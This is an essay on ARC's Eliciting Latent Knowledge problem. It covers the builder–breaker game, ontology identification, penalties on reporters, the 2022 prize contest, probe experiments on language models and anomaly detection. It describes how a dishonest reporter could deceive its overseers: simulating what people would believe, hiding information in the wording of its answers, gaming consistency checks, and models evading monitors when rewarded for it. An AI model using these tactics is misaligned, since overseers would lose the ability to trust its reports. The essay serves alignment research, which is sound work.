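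The direct translator is harder to define when the two nets are less alike. In one example, a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for the contents of every point in space. The translator has to find the point that contains the diamond and match it to one of the person's values. Christiano and colleagues admit they have no general way to say what these translations should be, or even why they should exist.

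"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" works out one case in full, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three simple rules. The predictor keeps track of every cell. Imaginary people in this world see only how many cells are on in each large block of the grid, and they think in terms of objects, one of which always has five cells and moves diagonally. Asked whether this object will be in a certain place at a certain time, the direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object and adds up the probabilities of all the histories of the grid in which that pattern is there at that time. The human simulator reduces each history to the counts that people would see, and reports what they would infer from them. The honest answer is clear in this world, so a training strategy that produces the human simulator has clearly failed.

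### Builder and breaker

The argument against the baseline is one round of a game the authors use as their research method. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, such as one where the predictor and the people use different Bayes nets. The builder then says which reporter the strategy should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter the strategy could produce instead. The builder may ask for more detail, point out a contradiction, or argue that training would find the good reporter after all. The breaker needs a new example if the builder's reply succeeds; otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

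Hubinger had used a similar game between a defender and an attacker in July to examine the two-headed network. The ELK report makes the rules explicit, and they favour the breaker. The breaker only needs a bad situation that is consistent and physically possible, and in which the strategy might produce the bad reporter, and doesn't have to show that the situation is likely. With the baseline strategy, the two reporters do equally well in training, and nobody has an argument that training would find the honest one.

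The authors demand so much because they fear that a method that works for AI systems of roughly human ability will stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another. They also think the demand makes research faster, because they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to try one on a real system. A strategy that works on paper will still need experiments. If none does, they hope to find a single example in which every strategy they can think of fails, and which makes people doubt whether the problem has a solution.

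In practice, the breaker can't use every conceivable failure. For example, a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana" to everything, would fit any training data from earlier years. The authors avoid examples like this because they think ordinary ways of discouraging needless complexity in a network would prevent such failures. The breaker has to give some reason why training might produce the bad reporter, and people can disagree about what counts as a reason.

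In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes to outsiders who proposed new strategies. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. Most proposals explored approaches the Center had already considered, and it had not expected so many people to arrive at the same ideas.

### Questions with clear answers

The breaker has to show that the reporter gave a wrong answer and that the model knew the right one. This would be impossible to settle if the question were vague or if nobody could say what the model knew, so the Alignment Research Center restricts the problem to straightforward questions. It describes the goal as getting models to answer honestly when the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it.

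The formal statement begins with an ordinary model, M, which developers train by gradient descent to do some task. A solution to ELK replaces M with a modified model that can also answer questions in ordinary language. To stay competitive, the modified model must do the original task about as well as M, take about the same time to run, and need a similar amount of computation to train. It must also not give an answer A to a question if it unambiguously "knows" that another answer, A′, is better.

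Christiano and colleagues list signs that together make a strong case that a model knows something, without defining "knows". Suppose someone asks whether the camera in the last row of the table is showing the room, and the reporter says that it is. The question is about a plain fact, and "yes" and "no" are very different answers. People roughly understand how tampering affects footage. The model can predict how people use words like "camera" and "tamper", even in hypothetical cases. Some feature of its internal computation tracks whether the camera is showing a recording, and this feature makes its forecasts more accurate. If nobody had tampered with the camera, the footage would have shown a bare pedestal, and the model's forecast for this plan would have been wrong. If all of this is true, it is hard to deny that the model knew about the tampering.

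"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also discusses borderline cases. An AI might describe the world in terms of constantly changing fields and have no notion of a solid object. If you ask it whether a chair is the one you sat on a minute ago, it should still say yes. If someone had secretly replaced the chair with an identical one, philosophers could argue about what makes a chair the same chair, especially if the replacement happened one tiny piece at a time. The report doesn't need to settle that argument, since either way it would be plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

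In another example, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says "7". If tiny machines in his brain made him say it, the AI may still call the answer random, because people had no better explanation for it. If she asks him for the capital of France and a machine in his brain makes him say "Paris", the AI would be wrong to say that he learned the answer at school. So the reporter has to reveal when the ordinary explanation for a normal-looking scene is wrong, but it doesn't have to give the right one. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano posted in November 2022, starts from the same distinction, between a diamond that stays in the vault and one that only appears to.

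Restricting the problem like this makes research easier, but the authors also think that answers to such mundane questions might be enough to use powerful AI safely. Christiano's *Inaccessible information* had said that what matters most is how far an action leaves people in a good position to flourish, which nobody can check. The ELK report, which he co-wrote, suggests a way to avoid asking an AI about this directly. You compare your possible selves tomorrow by asking simple questions about each, such as whether they have eaten and are unharmed. You then pick the one whose judgement you would most trust, who does the same for the following day, and so on. The people at the end of this chain may understand things that you don't, and the AI acts on its best prediction of what they would approve of. The authors call this proposal rough, and it assumes, among other things, that an AI can keep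 people safe while it competes with other AI systems for influence.

### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

Researchers had already studied how to map the predictor's variables to a person's variables, separately from Christiano's work on oversight. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* poses the problem of writing a program that, with unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a convenient goal because an amount of it can be defined precisely as the number of carbon atoms each bonded to four others, which avoids the difficulty of describing complicated human values to a machine.

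Even so, the programmers don't know how the finished agent will represent the world. If they define diamond in terms of carbon atoms, and the agent ends up modelling everything as smaller particles or as fields, nothing in its model is labelled "carbon". Someone has to find the part that corresponds to carbon, and the agent can't do so by maximising diamond, because it doesn't yet know what diamond is. An agent's ontology is the set of basic things in its model of the world, and the problem is to identify familiar things in an unfamiliar ontology.

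Christiano and colleagues say that people who take ELK seriously should give researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute significant credit for working on the problem long before they did. The earliest account they know of is *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems*, which proposes to match the states of an old model with the states of a new one so that both behave alike. They think tampering defeats this proposal as well. If the sensors make a robbed vault look exactly like a safe one, the method matches the robbed vault with the safe one, because that match best reproduces what people see.

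They also cite more recent work, starting with John Wentworth's "pointers problem", the question of what in the environment, or in another model of it, corresponds to the hidden variables in an agent's model. They regard this as essentially the same problem as theirs. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* discusses almost the same failure as the human simulator. By their account, Yudkowsky worried mostly about errors in the training data and about the human overseer being part of what the model represents, while they worry more that the human simulator may simply be easier to learn. They attribute this difference to different guesses about which part of the problem to study first.

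The ELK report differs from the older work in requiring answers only in clear cases, whereas earlier writers often wanted a translation good enough to judge unfamiliar futures. It deals with a model trained by gradient descent to make predictions, rather than an agent that changes its ontology as it learns. It also expresses less confidence that a trained network contains anything people would recognise as a model of the world.

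The authors considered the title "narrow ontology identification". They chose a new name because the differences from ontology identification seemed large enough to justify one, and because they wanted a name that would mean more to machine-learning researchers. Ontology identification is now the special case of ELK in which the predictor does inference in an unfamiliar model. The Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the publication, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and calls this closely related to ontology identification.

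The ELK report gives informed oversight much less attention, naming it in a footnote that lists places where Christiano and others had explored obstacles to debate and amplification. The report then assumes that those methods work as well as anyone could hope, because Christiano had come to think that the worst difficulties would remain even then. He had reached ontology identification by a different route, starting from the worry that training might produce a capable agent with its own goals. He looked for ways to learn what such an agent would know without building it, which led to imitative generalisation. The most obvious weakness of imitative generalisation was that people might be given an excellent model of the world and be unable to find anything they care about in it.

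The ELK report also revises his account from May 2021. The dishonest reporter now learns its own model of people instead of reusing the predictor's. This version needs fewer assumptions and applies even if the predictor knows nothing about people. The report calls the change a small step forward.

They describe several ways the two ontologies might differ. The AI might think in terms of atoms while people think in terms of solid objects, though real cases probably won't be so neat. Or it might predict history from principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual person's beliefs. They worry most about a mismatch so messy that people wouldn't recognise the AI's concepts as concepts at all. They point out that researchers who look inside large language models find some structures they recognise and many they don't.

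They were unsure whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. A predictor might also train smaller models as it works, or search for plans, and so contain further knowledge that its reporter can't reach.

### Doubts about the framing

Christiano and colleagues agree that no real neural network does its reasoning in one large Bayes net, but reply that a good training method shouldn't fail just because a predictor works in such a simple way. They also expect real networks to do something similar some of the time. They see no reason why messier reasoning would make honesty easier to train, though they allow that it may affect how large a model has to be before a method fails.

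A more serious doubt is whether a model has any determinate knowledge to report. A large network contains so many numbers that a flexible enough translator could probably read almost any meaning into them. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges a version of this problem in its discussion of interpretability. If a familiar concept corresponds to one artificial neuron, you can just look at the neuron, but if it corresponds to a very complicated function of the whole network, a reporter can "make up" the structure that people are looking for. You then need a rule for telling real structure from made-up structure, and such a rule would already be a plausible solution to ELK.

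"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says the research doesn't depend on a definition of knowledge yet. Every strategy it has examined fails in a case where the model obviously knew better, and it would count it as significant progress if people ever had to argue about whether the model did. I think this answer works for the breaker but not for the builder. A list of signs of knowledge is enough to show that a reporter is hiding something, but not that it is hiding nothing, because a model might hold important knowledge that shows none of the signs.

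Commenters on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post about what a general solution would imply, argued about a related assumption. If a method could learn where to draw the line in every case from a limited set of factual answers, and drawing it required some understanding of human values, where would the information about those values come from? One commenter suggested that it comes from assuming that a true line exists. The restriction to clear cases makes this assumption much weaker, since the line then only has to exist where nobody would dispute it.

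The restriction has a drawback, because some harm happens only in ways that people don't understand. In the ELK report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to be full of paperclips shows you a ten-second advertisement, and five years later you decide to devote your life to making them. A simple question wouldn't have revealed anything wrong at any point. The report suggests comparing the people you might have become if you had seen other advertisements that seemed just as harmless. If almost none of them care about paperclips, you should distrust the one who does. This comparison requires an AI that can describe what would have happened in all those cases, and the report leaves open whether a solution to ELK would provide it.

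*Elk shaving*, a short post sceptical of the whole enterprise, describes the report as a very narrow line of reasoning, surrounded by caveats, that lets people feel they are making progress. It also asks how trusting the reporter's answer is any different from trusting the AI not to deceive you. This second objection is less damaging than it sounds, because the problem is to find a way of training a reporter that gives you a reason to trust it other than its own claim to be honest.

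The complaint about narrowness is about the worst-case standard. A strategy can lose the game and still work on every system anyone ever builds. The baseline may be such a strategy, and the game gives no way to estimate how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues think that people who are optimistic about alignment usually believe either that ELK will be easy in practice, or that weaker AI systems, which people can still supervise, will solve the problem before it matters. They don't claim to have refuted either belief, but they would rather not depend on one of them being true. They expect the search for a worst-case solution to be useful even if it fails, because it shows where the best methods might break down and so what to measure in real systems.

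Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

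## How the earlier remedies fared against the 2021 problem

The human simulator gets a perfect score because it answers as the people who labelled the data would. Most of the remedies that Christiano and his collaborators had worked on since 2016 would make those people better informed. The ELK report considers these remedies in turn, then penalties on the reporter itself. The breaker finds a counterexample to every proposal, though some of the counterexamples need much stronger assumptions than others.

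### Labels from the person who did the tampering

In the 2016 problem, A had an advantage over its overseer because A had done the work. The first remedy gives that advantage to the person who labels the data. This trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then says what really happened.

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and is penalized, because the label now comes from the operator.

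The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who looks for all one hundred vulnerabilities. Perfect inference would take far too much computation, but the reporter only has to do as well as the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecast clean footage, it must have detected vulnerability 9, and the breaker can assume the reporter detects it too. If the predictor did not detect it, the direct translator also gets the answer wrong. The two reporters therefore score the same in training. They disagree later, when the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows.

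This counterexample works only if the AI knows something that is missing from the human picture of the world. If people could think of every trick the AI might use, a simulator of the thorough observer would do no harm.

### Amplification and the cost of science

An obvious response is to teach people about transistors. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean anything people do to improve their understanding, from reading a book to running an experiment. AI assistants trained by amplification or debate could greatly speed up this work, and an assisted operator could then stage attacks that rely on transistors. Christiano had doubted in 2020 that amplification would be enough on its own, but the breaker accepts here that the assistants are safe and describe their results as honestly as they can.

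The counterexample is that gradient descent may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than science. Gradient descent changes a network's weights in whatever direction improves its predictions, whether or not anyone understands the change, while science, even with assistants, only makes changes that people understand. The ELK report's example is a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train.

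The amount of computation matters because a solution has to be competitive. Suppose, with invented figures, that the predictor takes 100 units of computation to train and that an aligned alternative may use up to 110. Assistants good enough to teach people everything the predictor knows would take 1,000, so the developers can provide only some of that teaching. The breaker's reporter simulates the best-informed person that the computation budget can produce, and no label written within that budget can contradict it. The reporter will miss any tampering that depends on what that person never learned.

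Nobody has shown that gradient descent has this advantage. In a note, Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that a builder could win the round by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. They didn't see how to make that argument, because the breaker can answer "no" whenever the builder suggests a way for people to learn a particular fact. Since this counterexample relies on a limited budget, a reader asked whether they considered the problem solved with an unlimited one, and suspected that it was still open.

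In 2019, Christiano wanted a universal overseer, one that has all the knowledge a computation contains while using only slightly more resources. If the breaker in the ELK report is right about the resources assisted science requires, an overseer that has to discover everything that way can't be universal with so few resources, though it might be with many more. The 2019 argument for informed oversight then has no overseer to apply to, at least in the cases the breaker describes. The ELK report doesn't draw this conclusion about universality, but it seems to follow from the breaker's argument.

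Universality may still be possible, because the practical version of the 2019 proposal lets the overseer examine the computation, and reading knowledge out of a trained network might take much less compute than rediscovering it. But this approach requires a method for the overseer to read that knowledge.

### Adopting the model's picture of the world

Imitative generalisation was meant to close this gap by searching for the background knowledge that helps people predict best. In the vault example, the developers search through possible changes to people's picture of the world and keep the one that lets them forecast the footage best. Because the search can use gradient descent, it should give people the best picture the available compute allows, including anything that science would have been too slow to find.

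The hope is that people would learn about transistors and still think in terms of diamonds and robbers. In the worst case, the best picture of the world contains neither diamonds nor robbers, so people who adopt it can forecast the footage very well but can't use it to say whether the diamond is on the pedestal. The search might also keep the word "diamond" but change its meaning, which is worse if nobody notices.

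Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code that runs our universe and enough computing power to run it. Working out the rules might have taken civilisation tens of thousands of years, but with the code we might locate ourselves in it within a few years. The right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it.

They found this plausible but wanted to know how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model they were given. A procedure for doing so could define a training signal for the reporter, even if it was too slow to run in full. Without one, a search for a good correspondence may find a human simulator again. In 2019, Christiano had hoped that a careful Bayesian could test such correspondences, which he called bridging hypotheses, but two years later there was still no such test. In this round, the breaker therefore claims only that nobody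 has said what makes a translation correct. Translation may still be possible, and even easy to recognise.

By this stage, "human simulator" means something much more capable than a person watching a screen. In its account of the prize results, the Alignment Research Center says it means a model of the limit of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train another, and so on. It concedes that such a simulator might be too slow or complex for training to favour, or might even answer every question correctly. Showing either would require a new argument.

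### A theorem about feedback

These three remedies all change the labels, and a reporter can always simulate whoever produces those labels. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a version of this. They represent the training set-up as a causal influence diagram, which is like a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and reward.

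In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers see the same readings, so they can mark its answers about rainfall but not about sunshine, which no instrument measured. Sunshine still affects the readings, so the AI may have a good idea of whether there was any. The theorem covers agents that act optimally however the environment changes. If such an agent's reward depends on the true weather and it learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero, it stops reporting calm and infers the wind from the other readings.

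According to the theorem, no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. This holds even if all the feedback is correct, because training may produce an agent that gives the answers its evaluators would mark as true. The theorem is a worst-case result and doesn't estimate how likely the dishonest agent is. The proof also assumes that training doesn't favour any agent over an equally capable one. Training methods that favour simple or fast agents violate this assumption, and most of the penalties in the ELK report work this way.

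### Penalties on the reporter

Each penalty adds a term to the score that training minimises. The direct translator and the human simulator answer the training questions equally well, so training should find whichever has the smaller penalty.

Penalising complexity looks promising at first, because the human simulator needs its own complete model of how people reason, while the direct translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. In Christiano's account of May 2021, by contrast, simplicity had favoured the dishonest policy.

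The breaker makes the predictor bigger. The simulator, which models human reasoning, stays the same size, but the translator can grow without any obvious limit. In the Game of Life example, the translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object. As the objects get larger, these patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the rules that people use for the objects' behaviour grow more slowly. If the simulator takes a million bits to describe and the translator takes one bit for every thousand variables in the predictor, the simulator is simpler once the predictor has more than a billion variables.

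A penalty on computation time faces the same difficulty, because with 10^13 variables even looking up an answer may be slow. But the simulator also has to work through a person's whole picture of the world to answer a single question, whereas the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. The breaker's counterexample therefore has to assume that the training questions don't need very hard inference. Some inferences, such as reading an encrypted message, are infeasible, but both reporters may fail at those. Christiano and colleagues were much more hopeful about overcoming this counterexample than the earlier ones, since a clever enough data set might make honesty the fastest way to score well.

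"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also discusses penalising a reporter for relying on the later stages of the predictor's reasoning. The human simulator needs the finished footage to work out what a person would conclude from it, while the translator can stop earlier. Suppose a robber puts a false screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen tears long after the robber has gone. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor reaches the tear, because that is when a person would find out.

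The breaker replies with a scenario in which a robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if no one can ever tell. At that point, the predictor may not have determined whether the theft will happen, but it can already have determined that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show that either the diamond is safe or people will think so can stop sooner than an honest one. Training will favour this shortcut if it ever saves time on the training data.

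Another penalty uses the fact that a translator is specific to one predictor. A translator that finds the diamond by comparing variables 38 and 187 will give nonsense answers when attached to a different predictor. The human simulator only reads the footage, so it works with many predictors, and training could penalise it for that. But a bad reporter can include a description of its own predictor and give nonsense answers when attached to any other. This is easy when the predictor has a short description, as a simulation of physics might, even if it has an enormous number of variables.

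The last penalty is for inconsistency across situations. If two plans and their footage are nearly identical, but only one contains a clue that reveals the tampering, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that case looks suspicious. The breaker answers, much as Christiano had in 2020, that a reporter can learn to pass whatever consistency checks people apply. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight", because looking consistent across a huge number of possible situations might take more work than telling the truth.

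They were fairly optimistic after these rounds. They had first thought the hard part was finding any penalty that favours the translator, and several of their penalties do so in simple cases. If they had to handle a powerful AI in practice with little preparation, they would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and distrust any plan that even one reporter flagged. They thought this might plausibly work for ontology identification, but expected it would almost certainly break down for large models that carry out their own internal optimisation.

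### The contest of 2022

In the contest's early round, the Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people. According to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, eight people shared $70,000, including $20,000 for Sam Marks. Over the whole contest, the Center received 197 entries and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. A proposal earned a prize if it defeated the counterexamples already listed, but the Center still had a counterexample to each of the main winning ideas.

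The largest group of prizewinners proposed rewarding the reporter for being useful to another AI, for instance by helping it guess the predictor's internal state. A human simulator should be little help, since it describes only what the footage suggests. But the reporter can easily cheat by hiding the information in the wording of its answers, much as the cat pictures of 2016 could hide a message. Entrants responded by limiting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent. The reporter can then hide the information in its answers to questions the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The footage may also not settle whether someone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter may answer that question in whatever way carries the most information. The Center considered that possibility a substantial extra assumption and gave prizes to proposals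 that forced the Center to make one.

Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a robber makes repeated attempts at a theft, putting up the false screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the whole movement happens between two camera frames. The translator's answers barely change between the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator's switch suddenly from "gone" to "there". However, it is hard to decide when two situations are close. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers will also change suddenly.

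Some entrants proposed penalising any reporter whose internal workings would help to predict people's behaviour. This targets the human simulator's reliance on human inference. The idea earned only honourable mentions, because a reporter could evade the penalty by containing a model of people so scrambled that nobody could adapt it to another purpose. If simulating people is much simpler than translating, even a scrambled simulator may be simpler than a translator.

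Others proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. Honesty may be the simplest policy for a weak predictor, and each reporter would then need only a small change to work with the next predictor. The Center noted that many machine-learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason, expecting systems that are honest early in training to stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that develops a completely new way of making predictions, with no intermediate steps. Adding a human simulator for the new part may then be simpler than extending the translator, which would make the reporter honest about only some of what the predictor knows.

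One proposal would let the predictor hand part of its work to a second AI that reasons with the human picture of the world. The predictor would presumably have to describe the situation truthfully to get useful help, but it could instead describe an imaginary room with a computer running whatever calculation it needed, and have the second AI work out what the computer will display.

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the contest, described ELK as unsolved in the worst case and said that the situations in which the Center's strategies fail may or may not arise in practice. The contest didn't change that assessment, although the Center was pleased with the number and quality of the entries. It said that most covered familiar ground but several contained ideas or counterexamples it hadn't seen.

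### Experiments on language models

Later experiments mostly test whether particular methods work on existing language models, using questions whose answers the experimenters know. They are evidence about the average case. Most use a linear probe, which takes the numbers a network computes at one layer, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to classify a statement as true or false. The experimenters fit the weights to labelled examples, so a probe is a very simple kind of reporter.

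*The Truth Was Never Gone* (September 2026) studies probes trained on examples in which the true answer always matches the answer prescribed for the model. These labels can't distinguish a probe that has learned the truth from one that has learned the prescribed answer, which is the same problem as telling the direct translator from the human simulator. The paper reports that its probe inverts, which suggests that it had learned to follow the prescribed answer. But the probe reads the network just before the network answers, so it may only be picking up the next word.

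The same paper summarises other recent results. Kumar (2026) found that changing the writing style was enough to make probes on a 27-billion-parameter model do no better than guessing. This is a more ordinary weakness that better data can apparently fix, since training on varied styles restored nearly perfect detection. Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that monitors reading individual tokens were highly vulnerable when a model was rewarded for evading them. Their result is the closest to the vault example, where the planner searches for plans that the reporter will approve.

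*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), also from September, compares linear probes that differ mainly in their training data. In one set, the model gets the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after the opposite instruction. The largest set contains 129,776 responses. The choice of examples affects how well a probe can separate lying from other things that vary with it. It also affects what the probe detects, and some probes that their developers call deception detectors are effectively trained to detect lies. In data like these, the experimenters know which statements are false.

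*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, from March 2026, looks for knowledge in Chinese models that are already censored, so nobody has to train a model to keep secrets. To find a good probe, it tries ten versions of the instruction used in training and every layer of each model. For Qwen3 32B, the search selected layer 47. Choosing the best of so many probes requires some questions with known answers, but in the hard cases of ELK, no relevant questions have known answers.

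An early result was more encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues studied models fine-tuned to answer truthfully in some contexts and untruthfully in others. In the truthful contexts, the right answer and the model's output match, so a probe trained only there could have learned to track either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that when the model answered untruthfully, probes on its middle layers usually still gave the right answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the output. Probes trained on correct labels in the untruthful contexts recovered the right answer nearly as well as probes did in the truthful ones, so the fine-tuning had not erased the models' knowledge.

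The result from the middle layers fits the idea behind penalising a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor, since those layers come before the output. The experiment shows that a simple reporter can generalise honestly even when its training data allow a dishonest alternative. But the models had learned to give wrong answers to questions that people understand, so the experiment doesn't test knowledge that people lack the concepts to label.

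Probes may also find something other than knowledge. Burns and colleagues reported in 2022 that a method that looks for consistency could find directions related to truth in a network's activations without labels. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that such methods can pick out features that have nothing to do with what the model knows. Levinstein and Herrmann argued the same year that the lie-detecting probes of the time failed to generalise and were unlikely to measure belief at all.

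*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) proposes training the model itself instead of a probe. The model is trained under oversight of varying quality and is told how good that oversight is. When the model is in use, developers ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator would judge the answer. This is meant to make the model draw on knowledge that none of its actual evaluators had.

The Center had considered the same idea in 2022, when entrants suggested training on increasingly good human judgements and extrapolating to the truth. It objected that a model might learn to simulate an evaluator who is somewhat better than any in the data but can still be fooled. Labelling each judgement with its quality makes this harder, because the model has to reproduce the mistakes made at each level. But the model may then treat the labels as facts about how the data was produced. Since no judgement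 in training was labelled "ideal", the most likely explanation for that label might be that someone made an error. This is a worst-case objection, so the method could still help with ordinary models.

### Explaining behaviour instead of training a reporter

The Center moved on to an idea from an appendix to the ELK report. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven, and a good reporter's answers should reflect this. You could check whether they do by running the predictor and reporter on many inputs. There might also be a short explanation for the consistency, for example that a separate artificial neuron represents each fact and a strong connection links the two neurons. A translator's answers are consistent because the predictor contains this structure, while a simulator's are consistent because it searches for a coherent story. Christiano and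 colleagues were more excited about using this difference than about any other approach, but they couldn't yet say what counted as a "reason" for consistency.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) turns this into a way of spotting tampering. The developers look for an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in ordinary cases. If it forecasts a diamond for a new plan and the usual explanation doesn't account for that forecast, they treat the plan as suspect. They don't have to translate the predictor's concepts or know what the tampering looks like. When Mark Xu discussed the approach on AXRP, Filan (2023) described the hope as noticing strange events inside a network that might warn of a sudden turn against its users.

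To make this precise, the Center needed a mathematical account of explanations that fall short of proof, which its paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* poses as an open problem. Suppose a network misbehaves only when two internal conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a thousand. If you have no reason to think the conditions are connected, you estimate that the network misbehaves on one input in a million. If you then discover that one condition makes the other more likely, you raise the estimate. A formal theory would give rules for making and revising such estimates for a whole network.

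The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a tentatively optimistic answer. Given a definition of an explanation and a way to check one, finding explanations becomes a search in which candidates are easy to score. The Center also expected any obstacle to its plans to have a counterpart in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand neural networks by examining their parts.

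According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the later aim was to predict properties of a network's outputs, with a guarantee that the predictions would be at least as accurate as sampling. This work is again aimed at the worst case, and it would matter most for rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 99.9% chance of finding no failures.

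David Matolcsi worked at the Center as a theoretical researcher for a little over a year. In 2025 he explained why he had become sceptical. His posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, examine the plan to explain a model's behaviour and two uses for the explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating the probability of rare events.

Matolcsi's main doubt about finding explanations is what he calls capacity allocation. An explanation has limited computation and can't cover everything a large model does. The Center planned to score explanations by how well they account for what is important, and to let an algorithm build them piece by piece. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi says he thinks the allocation problem must be solved before anyone can explain anything interesting, and he considers it extremely hard. Nobody at the Center knew how to solve it. A commenter on the post thought purely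 computational systems were a clean part of the problem to work on, because researchers couldn't blame failures there on unexplained regularities in the outside world.

A researcher at the Center replied that the posts described its plan and the usual objections well. But the researcher personally thought the best case for the work didn't depend on the plan Matolcsi had criticised. If the Center could develop a formal framework for heuristic arguments and apply it convincingly to neural networks, the framework would quite likely be useful for something.
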